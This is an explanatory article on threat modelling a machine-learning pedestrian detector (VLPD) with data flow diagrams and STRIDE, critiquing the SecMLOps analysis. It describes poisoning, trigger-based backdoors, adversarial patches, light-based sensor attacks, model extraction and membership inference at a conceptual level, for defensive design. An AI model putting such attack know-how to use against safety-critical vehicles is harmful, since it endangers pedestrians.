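# Threat Analysis of a Machine-Learning Perception System with Data Flow Diagrams

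## Threat modelling, data flow diagrams and the pedestrian detector used as the example

Threat modelling means studying a system's design to identify threats, which are harmful things an attacker could do to the system, such as feeding false video to a car's pedestrian detector. Engineers use the resulting list to choose controls, which are measures that make a threat less likely or less harmful. They also use it to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once those controls are in place. Threat modelling is most useful early, when engineers can change the design by redrawing a diagram instead of rebuilding a product.

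People use the term "threat modelling" for several different activities. Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, groups approaches by whether they start from the assets worth protecting, the attacker or the software. Microsoft's method, which Shostack ran, starts from the software. The team draws how data moves through the system, then lists the threats to each part of the drawing.

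Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, divide the technique into four steps: draw the system, match each part of the drawing to the categories of threat that apply to it, use checklists to work out specific threats, and write them down. The team needs a first sketch of the architecture before it can start. It also has to state its security assumptions, for example that an attacker can listen in on the cable between a camera and the computer that reads it. If the team assumes the opposite, some threats no longer apply. The team then derives security requirements from the written threats. For example, the threat "someone replaces video frames on their way to the detector" might lead to the requirement that the detector accept only frames it can trace to the camera.

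Shostack's version also has four steps (diagramming, listing threats, mitigation and checking the result). Neither version includes a step for rating threats, so a team that wants to rank them has to add one. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds one for a pedestrian detector. It rates likelihood, which is the probability that someone carries out the threat, and system impact, which is what a successful attack does to the detector itself, such as making it miss people. It also estimates operational consequence, which is the effect on the people, vehicle or service relying on the detector. The results go in a threat matrix, a table of diagram parts against threat categories.

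### Data flow diagrams

A data flow diagram (DFD) is a drawing of a system built from four types of element. Shostack defines them briefly, and each has a plain counterpart in a camera system:

- An external entity is anything outside the team's control, drawn as a rectangle. Example: the outside company that supplies a ready-made vision model.
- A process is running code, drawn as a circle. Example: the program that looks for pedestrians in each frame.
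- A data store is data at rest, drawn as two parallel lines. Example: the disk that holds recorded footage.
- A data flow is information moving between other elements, drawn as an arrow. Example: the stream of frames from the camera to the detection program.

An interaction consists of a source, a data flow and a destination. Microsoft added the trust boundary to data flow diagrams, a dotted line or box that marks where data passes between parts trusted to different degrees. Shostack defines it more strictly, as a boundary between parts that operate at different privilege levels. A team that downloads street photographs from the internet to train its detector would draw a trust boundary between the internet and its training servers.

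A DFD has no decision rules and no loops, so it shows where data can go but not under what conditions. DFDs came out of structured analysis, a 1970s approach to designing software by breaking it into functions and the data that passes between them. Chris Gane and Trish Sarson published one notation in 1977, and Tom DeMarco described another in 1979. O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems*, a book chapter on drawing systems for threat analysis, notes that no formal standard defines the shapes, and it adds a few symbols of its own. According to Shostack, Microsoft chose DFDs for security work because they are easy to understand and centre on data, which many software attacks follow through a system.

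### STRIDE

The six threat categories, whose initials spell STRIDE, come from *The threats to our products*, a short Microsoft paper by Kohnfelder and Garg (1999). They recommended that all the company's product teams use the categories at the design stage. The paper appeared in an internal journal, and outsiders could not read it for more than a decade, according to the retrospective *20 Years of STRIDE*. The definitions below follow the original and Microsoft's current wording, and the examples apply them to a camera system.

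| Category | Meaning | Example in a camera system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as a legitimate user, device or program | A laptop on the car's network sends video while posing as the front camera |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An intruder edits the labels on stored training images |
| Repudiation | Being able to deny an action because nothing proves who did it | An employee replaces the detector's model file and no log records it |
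| Information disclosure | Exposing information to people who should not see it | A stranger copies street footage that shows people's faces |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable or unusable | Junk traffic on the network stops frames from reaching the detector |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that the system should have withheld | A contractor who may only view footage gains the right to install new models |

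The categories overlap. Kohnfelder and Garg note that elevation of privilege can enable tampering, and that spoofing can hide who carried out an action. A single attack may therefore fall into two or three categories, so they are more useful for finding threats than for classifying them.

Kohnfelder and Garg also used "threat" more broadly than most later security writing, to include accidents as well as malice. They distinguished a threat from a vulnerability, which is the flaw that makes the threat possible, and from an attack, which is the action that exploits the flaw. For example, a camera link with no integrity check is a vulnerability, false frames reaching the detector are the threat, and splicing those frames into the link is the attack. Kohnfelder and Garg were writing about operating systems, office programs and web services, not models that learn from data, so their examples were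 forged e-mail, unencrypted passwords and crashing servers.

### Perception systems and how attackers can mislead them

A perception system turns sensor readings into a description of its surroundings. In a pedestrian detector, a camera records an image as a grid of pixel values. A trained model, in effect a very large formula whose numerical settings come from examples, converts the grid into a list of detected objects, each with a box around its position and a confidence score. The software discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. In a self-driving car, the rest go to the software that plans steering and braking.

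Attackers have different opportunities in each of the model's two stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls these stages training and deployment. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's settings to reduce its errors on example images, which for a detector usually come with the correct answers attached. During deployment, or live use, the finished model makes predictions on new images that come without answers.

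An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model in live use produces a wrong output. The change may be too slight for a person to notice. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images of stop signs that models classified as speed limit signs. The attacker needs some influence over the model's input but does not need to alter the model.

In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes some of the training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. In the textbook case, a small white square in the corner of an image makes the model give whatever answer the attacker picked. Without the trigger, the model can perform normally, so ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal the backdoor. An attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoned data needs access to both the training images and the images that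 the deployed model processes, because the trigger has to appear in both. Someone who supplies the whole model can plant a backdoor more easily, which matters for detectors built on models from elsewhere.

All of these attacks can raise the miss rate, the share of real pedestrians that a detector fails to find:

miss rate = pedestrians missed ÷ (pedestrians found + pedestrians missed)

A detector that finds 180 of 200 pedestrians has a miss rate of 10%. The miss rate depends on the confidence threshold, because a lower threshold lets through more true detections and more false ones. Researchers therefore usually report a log-average miss rate. They measure the miss rate at nine thresholds, with false detections ranging from one per hundred images to one per image, and take the geometric mean. This number makes detectors comparable, but it doesn't measure how often a particular car will miss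 a pedestrian at the threshold it uses.

### The VLPD detector

Zhang and colleagues analysed VLPD, a detector whose name is short for "Vision-Language semantic self-supervision for Pedestrian Detection". Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023, *VLPD*) designed it to reduce two common errors: mistaking human-like objects such as traffic signs for people, and missing people who are far away or partly hidden. They made the detector recognise the surroundings as well as the pedestrians. Earlier detectors that did this explicitly needed people to label the surroundings in detail, which was very expensive.

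VLPD starts with a pretrained visual encoder, a neural network that converts an image into features, which are lists of numbers summarising each region. The encoder comes from CLIP, a vision-language model trained to represent pictures and sentences of similar meaning with similar numbers. Liu and colleagues keep one copy of the encoder frozen to produce training labels and train a second copy further as part of the detector.

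To make the labels, they give CLIP short sentences naming ground, buildings, trees, humans, traffic signs and four kinds of vehicle. They then measure how closely the frozen encoder's features at each point of the image match each sentence. This produces one score map per class, with high values where that class probably appears. These maps are pseudo labels, which are labels generated by a model instead of drawn by a person. The second encoder learns to reproduce them while learning to find pedestrians.

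Pseudo labels are coarse, and part of a clearly visible pedestrian may score higher as another class. Liu and colleagues address this with a contrastive step. For each class, they compute a prototype, a weighted sum of the features found where that class appears. Training then pulls the features of annotated pedestrians towards the pedestrian prototype and pushes them away from the prototypes for trees, signs and other classes.

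Finally, a detection head, the part of the network that makes predictions, produces three maps that give the pedestrians' centres, their heights and a small correction to each position. It then builds a box for each pedestrian from these maps, setting the width to 0.41 times the height.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts one at a time on CityPersons, a set of German street images. The figures are log-average miss rates in per cent. "Reasonable" is the standard test group of fairly large, mostly visible pedestrians.

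| Version of the detector | Reasonable | Small | Heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base detector with the CLIP encoder | 10.13 | 12.59 | 38.97 |
| With pseudo labels added | 9.70 | 12.57 | 36.50 |
| With the contrastive step as well (full VLPD) | 9.41 | 10.93 | 34.88 |

The pseudo labels barely improved detection of small pedestrians without the contrastive step. Even without an attack, the full detector missed about a third of heavily hidden pedestrians on this measure, and an attack makes its performance worse.

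Zhang and colleagues' description of VLPD as "bypassing the need for manual annotation" is true only of the surroundings. People still drew the boxes around the pedestrians in the training images, and the detector learns directly from those boxes. This is important for a threat analysis because an attacker could falsify the boxes, as Zhang and colleagues do in their own poisoning experiment by moving the centres of pedestrian labels.

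The pseudo labels and the contrastive step also exist only during training. In live use, the encoder extracts features and predicts its own score maps, and the detection head turns both into boxes. To corrupt the pseudo labels, an attacker has to reach the developer's computers or suppliers before the detector goes into a car. An adversarial example has to be placed in the camera's view, or inserted into the data coming from it, while the car is running.

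### Who does the analysis

MLOps, or machine learning operations, is the practice of continuously training, releasing, monitoring and updating models. Zhang and colleagues propose SecMLOps, a framework that adds security work to every stage of MLOps and divides it among eight roles, from business stakeholder to software engineer. Four of the roles take part in the threat analysis.

Before threat modelling starts, the solution architect, who designs the overall system, lists the system's assets with the business stakeholders. For VLPD, the list covers the raw images, features and pseudo labels, the pretrained encoders and the detection head, and the algorithms that link them. The team also checks which rules apply, including European data protection law and the road vehicle safety standard ISO 26262.

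The SecMLOps engineer, who is responsible for security testing and incident response, then leads a series of sessions with the architect and the data scientist. The architect maps the data flows (16 elements in the published diagram), and the data scientist identifies weaknesses specific to machine learning. For each threat the team finds, the SecMLOps engineer rates the likelihood from known attack patterns, the architect assesses the system impact, and the MLOps engineer, who runs the model and its infrastructure day to day, estimates the operational consequences.

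The division gives each judgement to someone with relevant knowledge, but it also leaves each rating to one person, and Zhang and colleagues do not report that anyone else rated the same threats independently. They also do not give the number or length of the sessions, or say whether different people filled the four roles. Their account is slightly inconsistent, because the paper's table of roles omits the MLOps engineer from the security analysis, while the text makes that engineer responsible for one of the three assessments.

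Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends a broader group, including software testers and product owners who can weigh security risk against business goals. It advises designating a notetaker and meeting for at least two hours, with most of the first hour spent agreeing on how the system works. Zhang and colleagues involve the business side earlier, for the assets and regulations, but do not mention it in the threat-rating sessions. They concede that eight specialised roles may overwhelm an organisation without much security expertise. A small team may have to give one person several roles, which weakens the separation of duties the arrangement relies on.

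## Drawing the data flow diagram

A team draws a data flow diagram in stages. It sets the scope, draws the whole system as one circle, splits the circle into its main processes, numbers the parts, marks the trust boundaries, and writes down its assumptions and assets. Later stages often expose earlier mistakes, so the team should expect to redraw. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) warns that such methods take significant manual effort and expert knowledge, both to model the system in enough detail and to find meaningful threats in the model.

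### Scope

The scope separates what the team will analyse from what it will treat as outside its control. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) treats a vehicle's vision system as the sensors that observe the surroundings, the software and models that interpret the readings, and the interfaces that pass the results to planning and control. It considers steering, braking and radio links to other vehicles only where these affect the vision system or depend on it.

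A detector that learns from data also has a development side, where people collect images, train the model and release it. Zhang and colleagues put training and live use in a single diagram. Analysts can then trace the effect of a poisoned image from the training set to the car, but they have to take care not to merge training inputs with live inputs that look the same.

### The context diagram

A context diagram, also called level 0, shows the system as one process surrounded by external entities, with an arrow for everything that enters or leaves. The team uses it to agree on who supplies and receives data before discussing the system's internals. For VLPD, Zhang and colleagues name two external entities. EE-1 provides raw images, and EE-2 provides pretrained models.

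Both of these entities send data in, and no external entity receives any. A pedestrian detector exists to inform other software, so its context diagram needs at least one outgoing arrow, to the planner or to tracking software, which links detections of the same person across frames. If the diagram shows no recipient, the team has no obvious place to record an attack on the finished list of boxes, such as deleting a pedestrian after the detector has found one. The diagram also won't help the team judge the operational consequence, which depends on what the planner does when a box is missing.

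EE-1 combines two suppliers of images. Zhang and colleagues write that tampering with its images can cause errors in both training and operation. In their experiments, the training images come from the published CityPersons dataset, whereas a car's live images come from its camera. An attacker needs access to a server or a download to alter the dataset, but may need only a printed poster at the roadside to alter a live image. If the team drew two entities, it could rate these threats separately and choose different controls for them.

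*SoK* (2026), a paper on attackers who collude across a machine-learning pipeline, lists eight parties a team can use as a checklist: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model owner, model trainer, service provider and client. EE-1 is roughly the data provider and EE-2 the model provider. The code provider has no counterpart in the VLPD case, although Liu and colleagues distribute the detector's code from a public repository, and Zhang and colleagues built their attacks and defences with two outside libraries. Someone who tampered with a library used for training could change the detector without altering any images. A model trainer could also attack the system, for example by altering the training settings, so a team that hires another company to train its model should draw that company outside the circle.

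### Level 1 and the numbering

At level 1, the team replaces the single circle of the context diagram with the main processes, the data stores and the flows between them. Every arrow in the context diagram must reappear, attached to a particular process. The team then gives each element a prefix and a number, so that a row in the threat matrix refers to one place in the drawing. Zhang and colleagues number 16 elements but describe some in more detail than others.

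| Element | Description in the text |
|---|---|
| EE-1 | Provides raw images |
| EE-2 | Supplies pretrained models |
| P-1 | Extracts features from images |
| P-2 | Generates pseudo labels |
| P-3 | Trains the detector |
| P-4 | Runs the deployed detector |
| DF-1 | Brings raw images to P-1 |
| DF-2 to DF-7 | No individual description |
| DS-1 to DS-3 | No individual description; a leak could reveal models or operational details |

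Zhang and colleagues number only seven flows, but the diagram has nine parts (two external entities, four processes and three stores), and connecting them all takes at least eight flows. Either some part of the system is cut off from the rest, or some arrows share a number or have none. An arrow without its own number has no row in the matrix, so nobody rates it separately.

DF-1 also covers too many kinds of data. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the entry point for raw images, but they also trace compromised pretrained models through it and say that attackers inject false pedestrian labels there. Images, models and labels come from different suppliers and need different checks. For example, a supplier's digital signature can show that nobody has altered a model file since its release, but not that a person placed a bounding box correctly.

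### What a machine-learning pipeline adds

OpenSSF's *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)* (2025) identifies training datasets, models and inference pipelines as components that introduce new weaknesses into software. A diagram of a machine-learning system needs elements that an ordinary software diagram lacks. The table compares five of them with the VLPD case.

| Addition | Treatment in the VLPD case |
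|---|---|
| Training images | Share EE-1 with live images |
| Pretrained weights (the model's learned settings) | Come from EE-2 |
| Pedestrian boxes drawn by people | No external entity supplies them |
| Model registry (the store of released models) | Part of the general framework, but the text does not match it to any of the three stores |
| Loop from live data back to training | Part of the general framework, but none of the four processes collects or approves new data |

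The missing annotators are a serious gap, since Zhang and colleagues' own poisoning experiment falsifies the annotators' boxes. Zhang and colleagues also leave the boxes out of their list of data assets. A fuller diagram would show the annotators as an external entity, with a flow from them to a label store and another from the store to P-3.

In the SecMLOps framework, the registry holds each model's architecture, status, logs and performance figures. Zhang and colleagues' security policy requires the team to return to the last verified model after an attack, so the team needs trustworthy copies of old versions. An attacker who can write to the registry could replace both the next release and the fallback copy. This threat is much easier to notice when the diagram gives the registry its own symbol, with separate arrows for the people who add models and the vehicles that download them.

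*MLOPS in a multicloud environment* (2024) describes a pipeline with a retraining loop. A camera sends images to a preprocessing service, and the system stores the processed images for periodic retraining. Because live inputs become training data, an attacker could influence the next model by repeatedly placing a misleading object in front of the cameras, without entering the developer's network. The loop also makes backdoors easier to plant, since the same roadside object could supply the trigger during training and activate the backdoor later. Zhang and colleagues require checks on new data before retraining, but a team can analyse those checks as part of the system only if it includes them in the diagram.

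Three of the sketches in Shostack + Friends' *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* show different sources of training data. Their left sides are almost identical, so the differences on the right stand out. One depicts Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist material from Twitter. According to the post, the sketch probably misrepresents how Tay learned, but the important point is the absence of any data quality process. A team working on a pedestrian detector could draw two similar diagrams, one in which live images go straight into the training store and one in which they first pass through a checking process.

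### Trust boundaries

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) draws eight trust boundaries around the parts of a healthcare system built on a language model, including one for model management and one for data logging. It treats every flow that crosses a boundary as a potential attack path and assumes flows within a boundary are secure.

Zhang and colleagues do not discuss trust boundaries in their threat analysis. A team could place one between the outside suppliers and the training servers, and another between the training servers and the vehicle. A third, inside the vehicle, could separate the detector's computer from the rest of the network. If the car sends images back for retraining, images and model updates cross the boundary between vehicle and developer in opposite directions. The car has to verify that an update came from the developer, and the developer has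 to consider whether an image from a genuine car shows a staged scene.

### Assumptions and assets

An assumption can rule out a threat, so the team should record the assumption next to that threat. Embrace the Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* does this for Husky AI, a demonstration program that decides whether a photograph shows a husky. It lists the threat of an attacker uploading many wrongly labelled images, and notes that this does not currently apply because the program does not learn from users' uploads. If the developers later train on uploads, they will know which threat to reconsider.

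For VLPD, the team should write down whether live images return to training, who labels them, whether the car checks the origin of a new model, and which other devices share the camera's network. It should also record which controls already exist. Zhang and colleagues draw their proposed controls into the same diagram they use for the threat analysis, which makes it hard to tell whether a rating applies to the system before or after those controls are added. Drawing one diagram without the planned controls and another with them would remove the ambiguity.

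The asset list should include ordinary items as well as models and data. Embrace the Red lists the programming notebook used to build Husky AI, the key for the image search service, and the keys that give engineers remote access. Zhang and colleagues' list for VLPD includes no passwords, access keys or training scripts. An intruder with an engineer's access key might change the images, labels and model without knowing anything about machine learning.

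### Light, laser pulses and the cyber-physical diagram

An attacker can also reach a perception system through the scene in front of it. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a model read the limit as 80 km/h. Another attack, GhostStripe, used flickering light-emitting diodes. Because many cameras record an image row by row, the flicker produced stripes in the image that people could not see on the sign, and a model misread traffic signs as a result. Attackers could also show fake pedestrians on an electronic display to make a car brake. Lidar sensors, which measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses, can register false objects when an attacker sends them pulses. VLPD uses only camera images, so these lidar attacks would matter only in a vehicle that combined cameras with lidar.

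A conventional data flow has a sender, a format and a channel that engineers can protect, but light from a street has no sender to authenticate. An attacker can manipulate the scene before the camera records it, and encrypting the camera cable doesn't prevent this. The checksums and digital signatures that Zhang and colleagues propose would confirm that the frame was intact, but the detector would still receive an image of the manipulated scene.

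*Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) adds an element called the Physical Link for anything that connects a device to the physical world, such as a microphone, battery or motor. In a pedestrian detector, the camera would be a Physical Link. The paper also adds a separate hardware diagram, which shows processors, memory chips and circuit boards with the usual DFD shapes but no data flows. A second new element, the Interface, appears only in the hardware diagram and represents a connection such as Wi-Fi, USB or JTAG, a port that engineers use to test and debug circuit boards. The team can then link the two diagrams, for example by noting which memory chip holds the detector's model file.

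Liebl and colleagues tested the notation on fourth-year computing students, who had up to three hours to analyse a shoulder-worn companion robot that works as a voice assistant and health monitor. One group used the extended notation and the other an ordinary DFD, both in the same software. The researchers counted an attack scenario as relevant if it was probably correct and more specific than a generic STRIDE or privacy category. The first four rows below are averages per student.

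| Measure | Extended notation | Ordinary DFD |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant attack scenarios | 49.9 | 27.3 |
| Relevant scenarios about privacy | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Relevant scenarios from the hardware model | 29.1 | 9.5 |
| Minutes spent in the software | 111 | 120 |
| Students who drew the microphone | 93% | 42% |
| Students who drew the JTAG port | 86% | 8% |

Students with the extended notation found about 28 scenarios through the standard elements, almost the same number as the other group, so the new elements account for nearly all the difference between the groups. However, the software gave these students ready-made symbols for items such as the microphone and the JTAG port, and adding a symbol automatically led to further scenarios. Liebl and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effects would have required further groups without the ready-made symbols. A plain checklist of sensors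 and ports might have produced much of the same gain.

The paper also contains two errors. It reports 12 students in the extended group and 14 in the other, but the percentages fit the reverse, since 93% is 13 out of 14 and 42% is 5 out of 12. It also calls the difference in privacy scenarios statistically significant in the results section but not significant in the discussion. The test compares every student in one group with every student in the other, and the extended group came out ahead in the equivalent of 160.5 of the 168 pairs, which supports the results section.

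Liebl and colleagues also surveyed 15 people from device manufacturers and security service providers, two of whom worked in the automotive field. All agreed that a hardware model was worth creating, and about three quarters that the new elements added value, although some could not clearly distinguish a Physical Link from an Interface. Liebl works for emgarde, which offers a version of the software used in the experiment. Neither study involved a vehicle or an attack with light. The studies give some evidence that people draw more sensors and ports when the notation includes elements for them, but no evidence that analysts who draw a camera this way will think of attacks using mirrors or flickering lamps.

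### How much detail to draw

A team can expand each level 1 process into a more detailed level 2 diagram, and so on down to individual files and network connections. *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving*, by Ma, a cybersecurity engineer at the self-driving company PlusAI, gives a hypothetical example of what a team can miss by stopping early. Programs on a vehicle's computer exchange messages through a network socket, a connection point that other programs can open. The socket requires no authentication, and any program on the computer can reach it. An attacker who gained access to the computer could send false messages to the perception, planning and control software. The weakness is two levels below the architecture diagrams that the team used for its threat analysis.

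An arrow labelled "camera frames" in a data flow diagram would be accurate but wouldn't show flaws in the code that handles the frames. Ma gives an example of a typical written threat, in which an attacker sends malformed sensor data to the software that estimates the vehicle's position. In the code, an engineer might find more specific flaws, such as a message reader that doesn't check the length of its input, shared memory with loose access rights, and no authentication. According to Ma, security teams often receive design documents without access to the code, so their analysis can cover every documented component and still miss an exposed connection. Ma therefore advises them to read the code and attack the system themselves before they finalise the threat model.

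This argument also counts against the assumption in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* that flows within a trust boundary are secure. Ma considers internal connections the most dangerous attack paths in self-driving software, because engineers designed them for speed and predictability and assumed the sender was legitimate. Ma's article is a company blog post and has no data on how often such weaknesses occur. Still, Liebl and colleagues agree that DFDs suit architectural problems better than implementation defects.

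A team cannot draw every connection in millions of lines of code. It can reasonably split an element when the parts have different suppliers, access rights or controls, and start with the parts that directly affect the vehicle's behaviour. In VLPD, P-2 deserves a closer look under this rule. The score maps depend on lists of numbers that Liu and colleagues generate only once, by running CLIP on the class names. The trained detector compares image features with the same lists in live use, so they must be installed in the car with the model. Someone who swapped the entries for "human" and "traffic sign" could corrupt the score maps without changing any image or any weight in the neural network. A level 2 diagram could show the lists as a data store with its own access rights, whereas a level 1 diagram can easily hide them inside a process.

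### Adding assets and priorities to the diagram

*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) uses an extended notation, eDFD, to add risk information to the diagram before the team looks for threats. The team marks each important asset's source, destination and security objectives, such as confidentiality or integrity (protection against unauthorised change), and gives each objective a priority. It also labels the type of communication channel and notes the assumptions made, including any existing protection.

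For VLPD, a team might mark the live camera frames as an asset, with the camera as source and P-4 as target. It might give high priority to integrity, because a false frame can hide a pedestrian, and lower priority to confidentiality. It would label the channel as the vehicle's internal network and note whether the camera authenticates its frames.

The team uses these notes to follow the assets with high-priority objectives through the diagram, and considers only threats that directly affect those objectives. For the camera frames, it would examine tampering and set aside information disclosure. It also skips threats to an element if it assumes that a security mechanism already protects that element. This leaves fewer threats to discuss, but the team must first extract the extra information from the documentation by hand and agree on it. A wrong assumption also does more harm than in an ordinary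 DFD. If the team notes that the camera link is authenticated but the engineers never implemented the check, the team will skip threats to a link that an attacker could use.

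## Listing the threats to each element

After finishing the diagram, the team checks each element in turn for threats in each STRIDE category. Microsoft's engineers at first did this in large meetings, where they asked what the spoofing or tampering threat might be for every part of the diagram. This was too haphazard, according to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* The engineers later noticed that some categories apply only to certain types of element, and they put this in a chart.

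### The element-to-category chart

The first two columns below reproduce the standard version from *Threat Modeling* by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues. The other columns apply it to the 16 elements of the VLPD diagram. Each cell pairs one element with one category.

| Element type | Categories | Elements in VLPD | Cells to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | 2 | 4 |
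| Process | All six | 4 | 24 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 7 | 21 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 | 9 |
| Total | | 16 | 58 |

When an external entity is a person, someone can pose as that person, and the person can deny having done something, but the other four categories make little sense. A data store has no privileges of its own for an attacker to elevate. A process is exposed to all six categories because it runs code, handles data and acts under an identity.

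Some versions of the chart add repudiation to data stores because stores often hold logs. An attacker can delete log entries, or flood the log with so many that the important ones disappear. Shostack adds repudiation only for stores that are logs. If all three VLPD stores held logs, the team would have 61 cells to examine.

The team uses each cell as a prompt to look for threats, and may find several. Tampering with DF-1, for example, covers altered images, false labels and a replaced pretrained model, because Zhang and colleagues route all three through that flow. The team may also find no threat in a cell that it wants to act on. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* notes that every data flow is open to its three categories of threat, whether or not the team cares about them. The team should therefore record why it set a cell aside, so that later readers know the cell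 wasn't overlooked.

Zhang and colleagues rate all 16 elements for all six categories, which makes 96 cells. Rating only the 58 cells in the chart would have lost little in this case. They give a low likelihood to 31 of the 38 cells that the chart leaves out. Three of the other seven concern repudiation at the data stores, which the version of the chart for logs includes. The remaining four largely repeat threats that the chart covers elsewhere. For instance, tampering with the images from EE-1 is hard to separate from tampering with DF-1, which carries them.

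The number of cells depends on the diagram as well as the chart. Adding the people who label the images, a store for their labels and the two flows that connect them to training would add 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 cells, for a total of 69. Because the team applies the chart only to elements in the diagram, it does not help them find threats to elements they left out.

The evidence behind the chart is also hard to check because, according to Shostack, it comes from an unpublished analysis of publicly catalogued software flaws and cases handled by Microsoft's security response team. The chart focuses on the kinds of problem that Microsoft issues updates for, and Shostack does not claim that it applies everywhere. As an example of a possible addition, Shostack gives information disclosure by an external entity, which would cover some privacy problems. A team that sends street footage to an outside labelling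 company would want to add that cell, since the company's staff could leak pictures of people's faces.

### What the categories mean for a perception model

*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) lists 42 threats to self-driving vehicles, the first of which is spoofing a sensor's identity. During development, someone could pose as EE-2 and supply a pretrained model with a backdoor. A program could also pose as a process, such as the training process P-3, and collect the training images or deliver its own model to the car. Authentication helps against all of these, but it only establishes who sent the data, so a genuine supplier can still send a bad model.

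Tampering covers poisoned images, false labels and altered weights. Gupta and Passerone describe poisoning with a short formula:

D′ = D ∪ Δ, where |Δ| ≤ ε

D is the clean training set, Δ is the set of samples the attacker controls, and ε is the largest number of samples the attacker can change. The attacker chooses Δ to maximize the trained model's errors while keeping D′ similar enough to D to pass the developer's checks. As written, the formula only adds samples. To represent a pedestrian box that someone has moved, it would also have to remove the original sample from D.

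A poisoner may want the model to perform worse on everything, on a few chosen images, or on one group of inputs while its overall accuracy stays normal. Making it worse on everything generally requires access to more of the data than the other two goals. For example, an attacker with less access might instead try to make the detector miss wheelchair users. Wheelchair users make up a small share of the pedestrians in most street images, so the average miss rate might barely change. A team that tests only the average could overlook the attacks that are easiest to carry out.

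Someone who can write to the model file can alter the weights directly, without tampering with the training data. Gupta and Passerone call this logic corruption, a term they also apply to poisoning that corrupts the model. They consider it the most direct safety risk among attacks on the model itself because, unlike stealing the model, it changes the system's decisions.

Teams can easily overlook repudiation. Wong Paz and colleagues list 42 threats, of which 17 are tampering and none are repudiation. If they had worked through the chart element by element, the empty category would have stood out. In a machine-learning system, repudiation typically involves unlogged retraining. An engineer retrains the detector on altered data and releases it, and afterwards nobody can show which data was used or who approved the result. The team then can't tell which earlier version is safe to restore.

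Zhang and colleagues describe repudiation mainly as unauthorised changes that nobody notices, which is close to tampering. Their security policy more directly addresses the lack of evidence that makes repudiation possible. It requires a signed record of the dataset versions, training settings and computers used for each deployed model. Both the data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer must approve each version.

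Information disclosure includes two attacks specific to learned models. In model extraction, an attacker copies the model or trains an imitation on its outputs for many queries. The attacker can then use the copy to prepare adversarial examples without touching the real system. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular image was in the training set. Usually, the attacker trains shadow models on known images and studies how their confidence scores differ between training images and other images. The attacker then looks for the same difference in the target model's scores.

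Membership inference would reveal little about a detector trained only on CityPersons, because anyone can look up which images that dataset contains. It matters more if the developer adds footage from customers' cars, since a match could show that a certain car was on a certain street.

Adversarial training, one of the controls that Zhang and colleagues propose for VLPD, trains a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to resist them. Gupta and Passerone report that models hardened this way are particularly vulnerable to membership inference, and that the leakage grows with the model's robustness. A team that adopts adversarial training should therefore recheck the information disclosure cells for the training and serving processes.

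Denial of service can start at the sensor. An attacker can dazzle a camera or lidar with a strong light, cover it, or, in an example from Wong Paz and colleagues, smash it with a hammer. Zhang and colleagues focus on DF-1. If no images arrive through DF-1, P-1 cannot extract features, and the processes after it stop too.

An attacker can also slow the model down without interrupting its data. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), a framework for generative AI, gives the example of "sponge examples", inputs designed to maximise a model's energy use and response time. For a moving car, a correct detection that arrives too late may be no better than a missed one. In a pedestrian detector, an image full of person-like shapes might produce so many candidate boxes that the software handling them falls behind. Zhang and colleagues' STRIDE analysis covers interrupted data but not such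 inputs, and the firewalls they propose against denial of service would not stop a crowded image from a genuine camera.

Elevation of privilege means taking over a process. Someone who starts with permission to submit training images and ends up able to run commands on the training server could change the labels, the training settings and the logs. In the car, someone who took over P-4 could delete pedestrians from its output without fooling the model. Wong Paz and colleagues list malicious code in a wireless software update as one route.

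### Threats that fit the categories badly

An attacker might put up a printed pattern by the road that keeps the detector from seeing a person standing next to it. Zhang and colleagues list adversarial examples under spoofing of EE-1, while Wong Paz and colleagues list patterns that confuse object detectors under tampering. The attacker hasn't posed as the image supplier or altered a file or message, but both labels are defensible because the pattern makes the scene look like something it isn't and changes the data that the model receives.

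Sources also disagree about whether such an attack breaks any access rule. *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020) discusses an example from a Microsoft catalogue of machine-learning failures, in which an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model classifies a normal scan as abnormal. Microsoft's view was that the attacker needs no special privileges. In the post's sketch of the hospital's system, however, the attacker has to put the altered image back into the store of clinical images, which requires write permission. On this view, the attack includes ordinary tampering, and drawing the system makes that obvious.

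For a pedestrian detector, the answer depends on where the attacker acts. Changing a frame on the car's internal network requires access that the attacker should not have, as in the X-ray case, so the blog post's objection holds. Microsoft's original claim holds for an attacker who puts up a poster, because the camera records whatever is in front of it and the attacker needs no access to the system.

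The choice of label matters because STRIDE pairs each category with a security property, so the label affects which controls the team considers. Authentication guards against spoofing and integrity guards against tampering, but neither protects the detector from a roadside pattern. For example, a table by Wong Paz and colleagues describes "smartphone spoofing" as placing fake objects in the car's field of view and files it under tampering, but recommends authenticating GPS signals, which would have no effect on a fake object in front of a camera.

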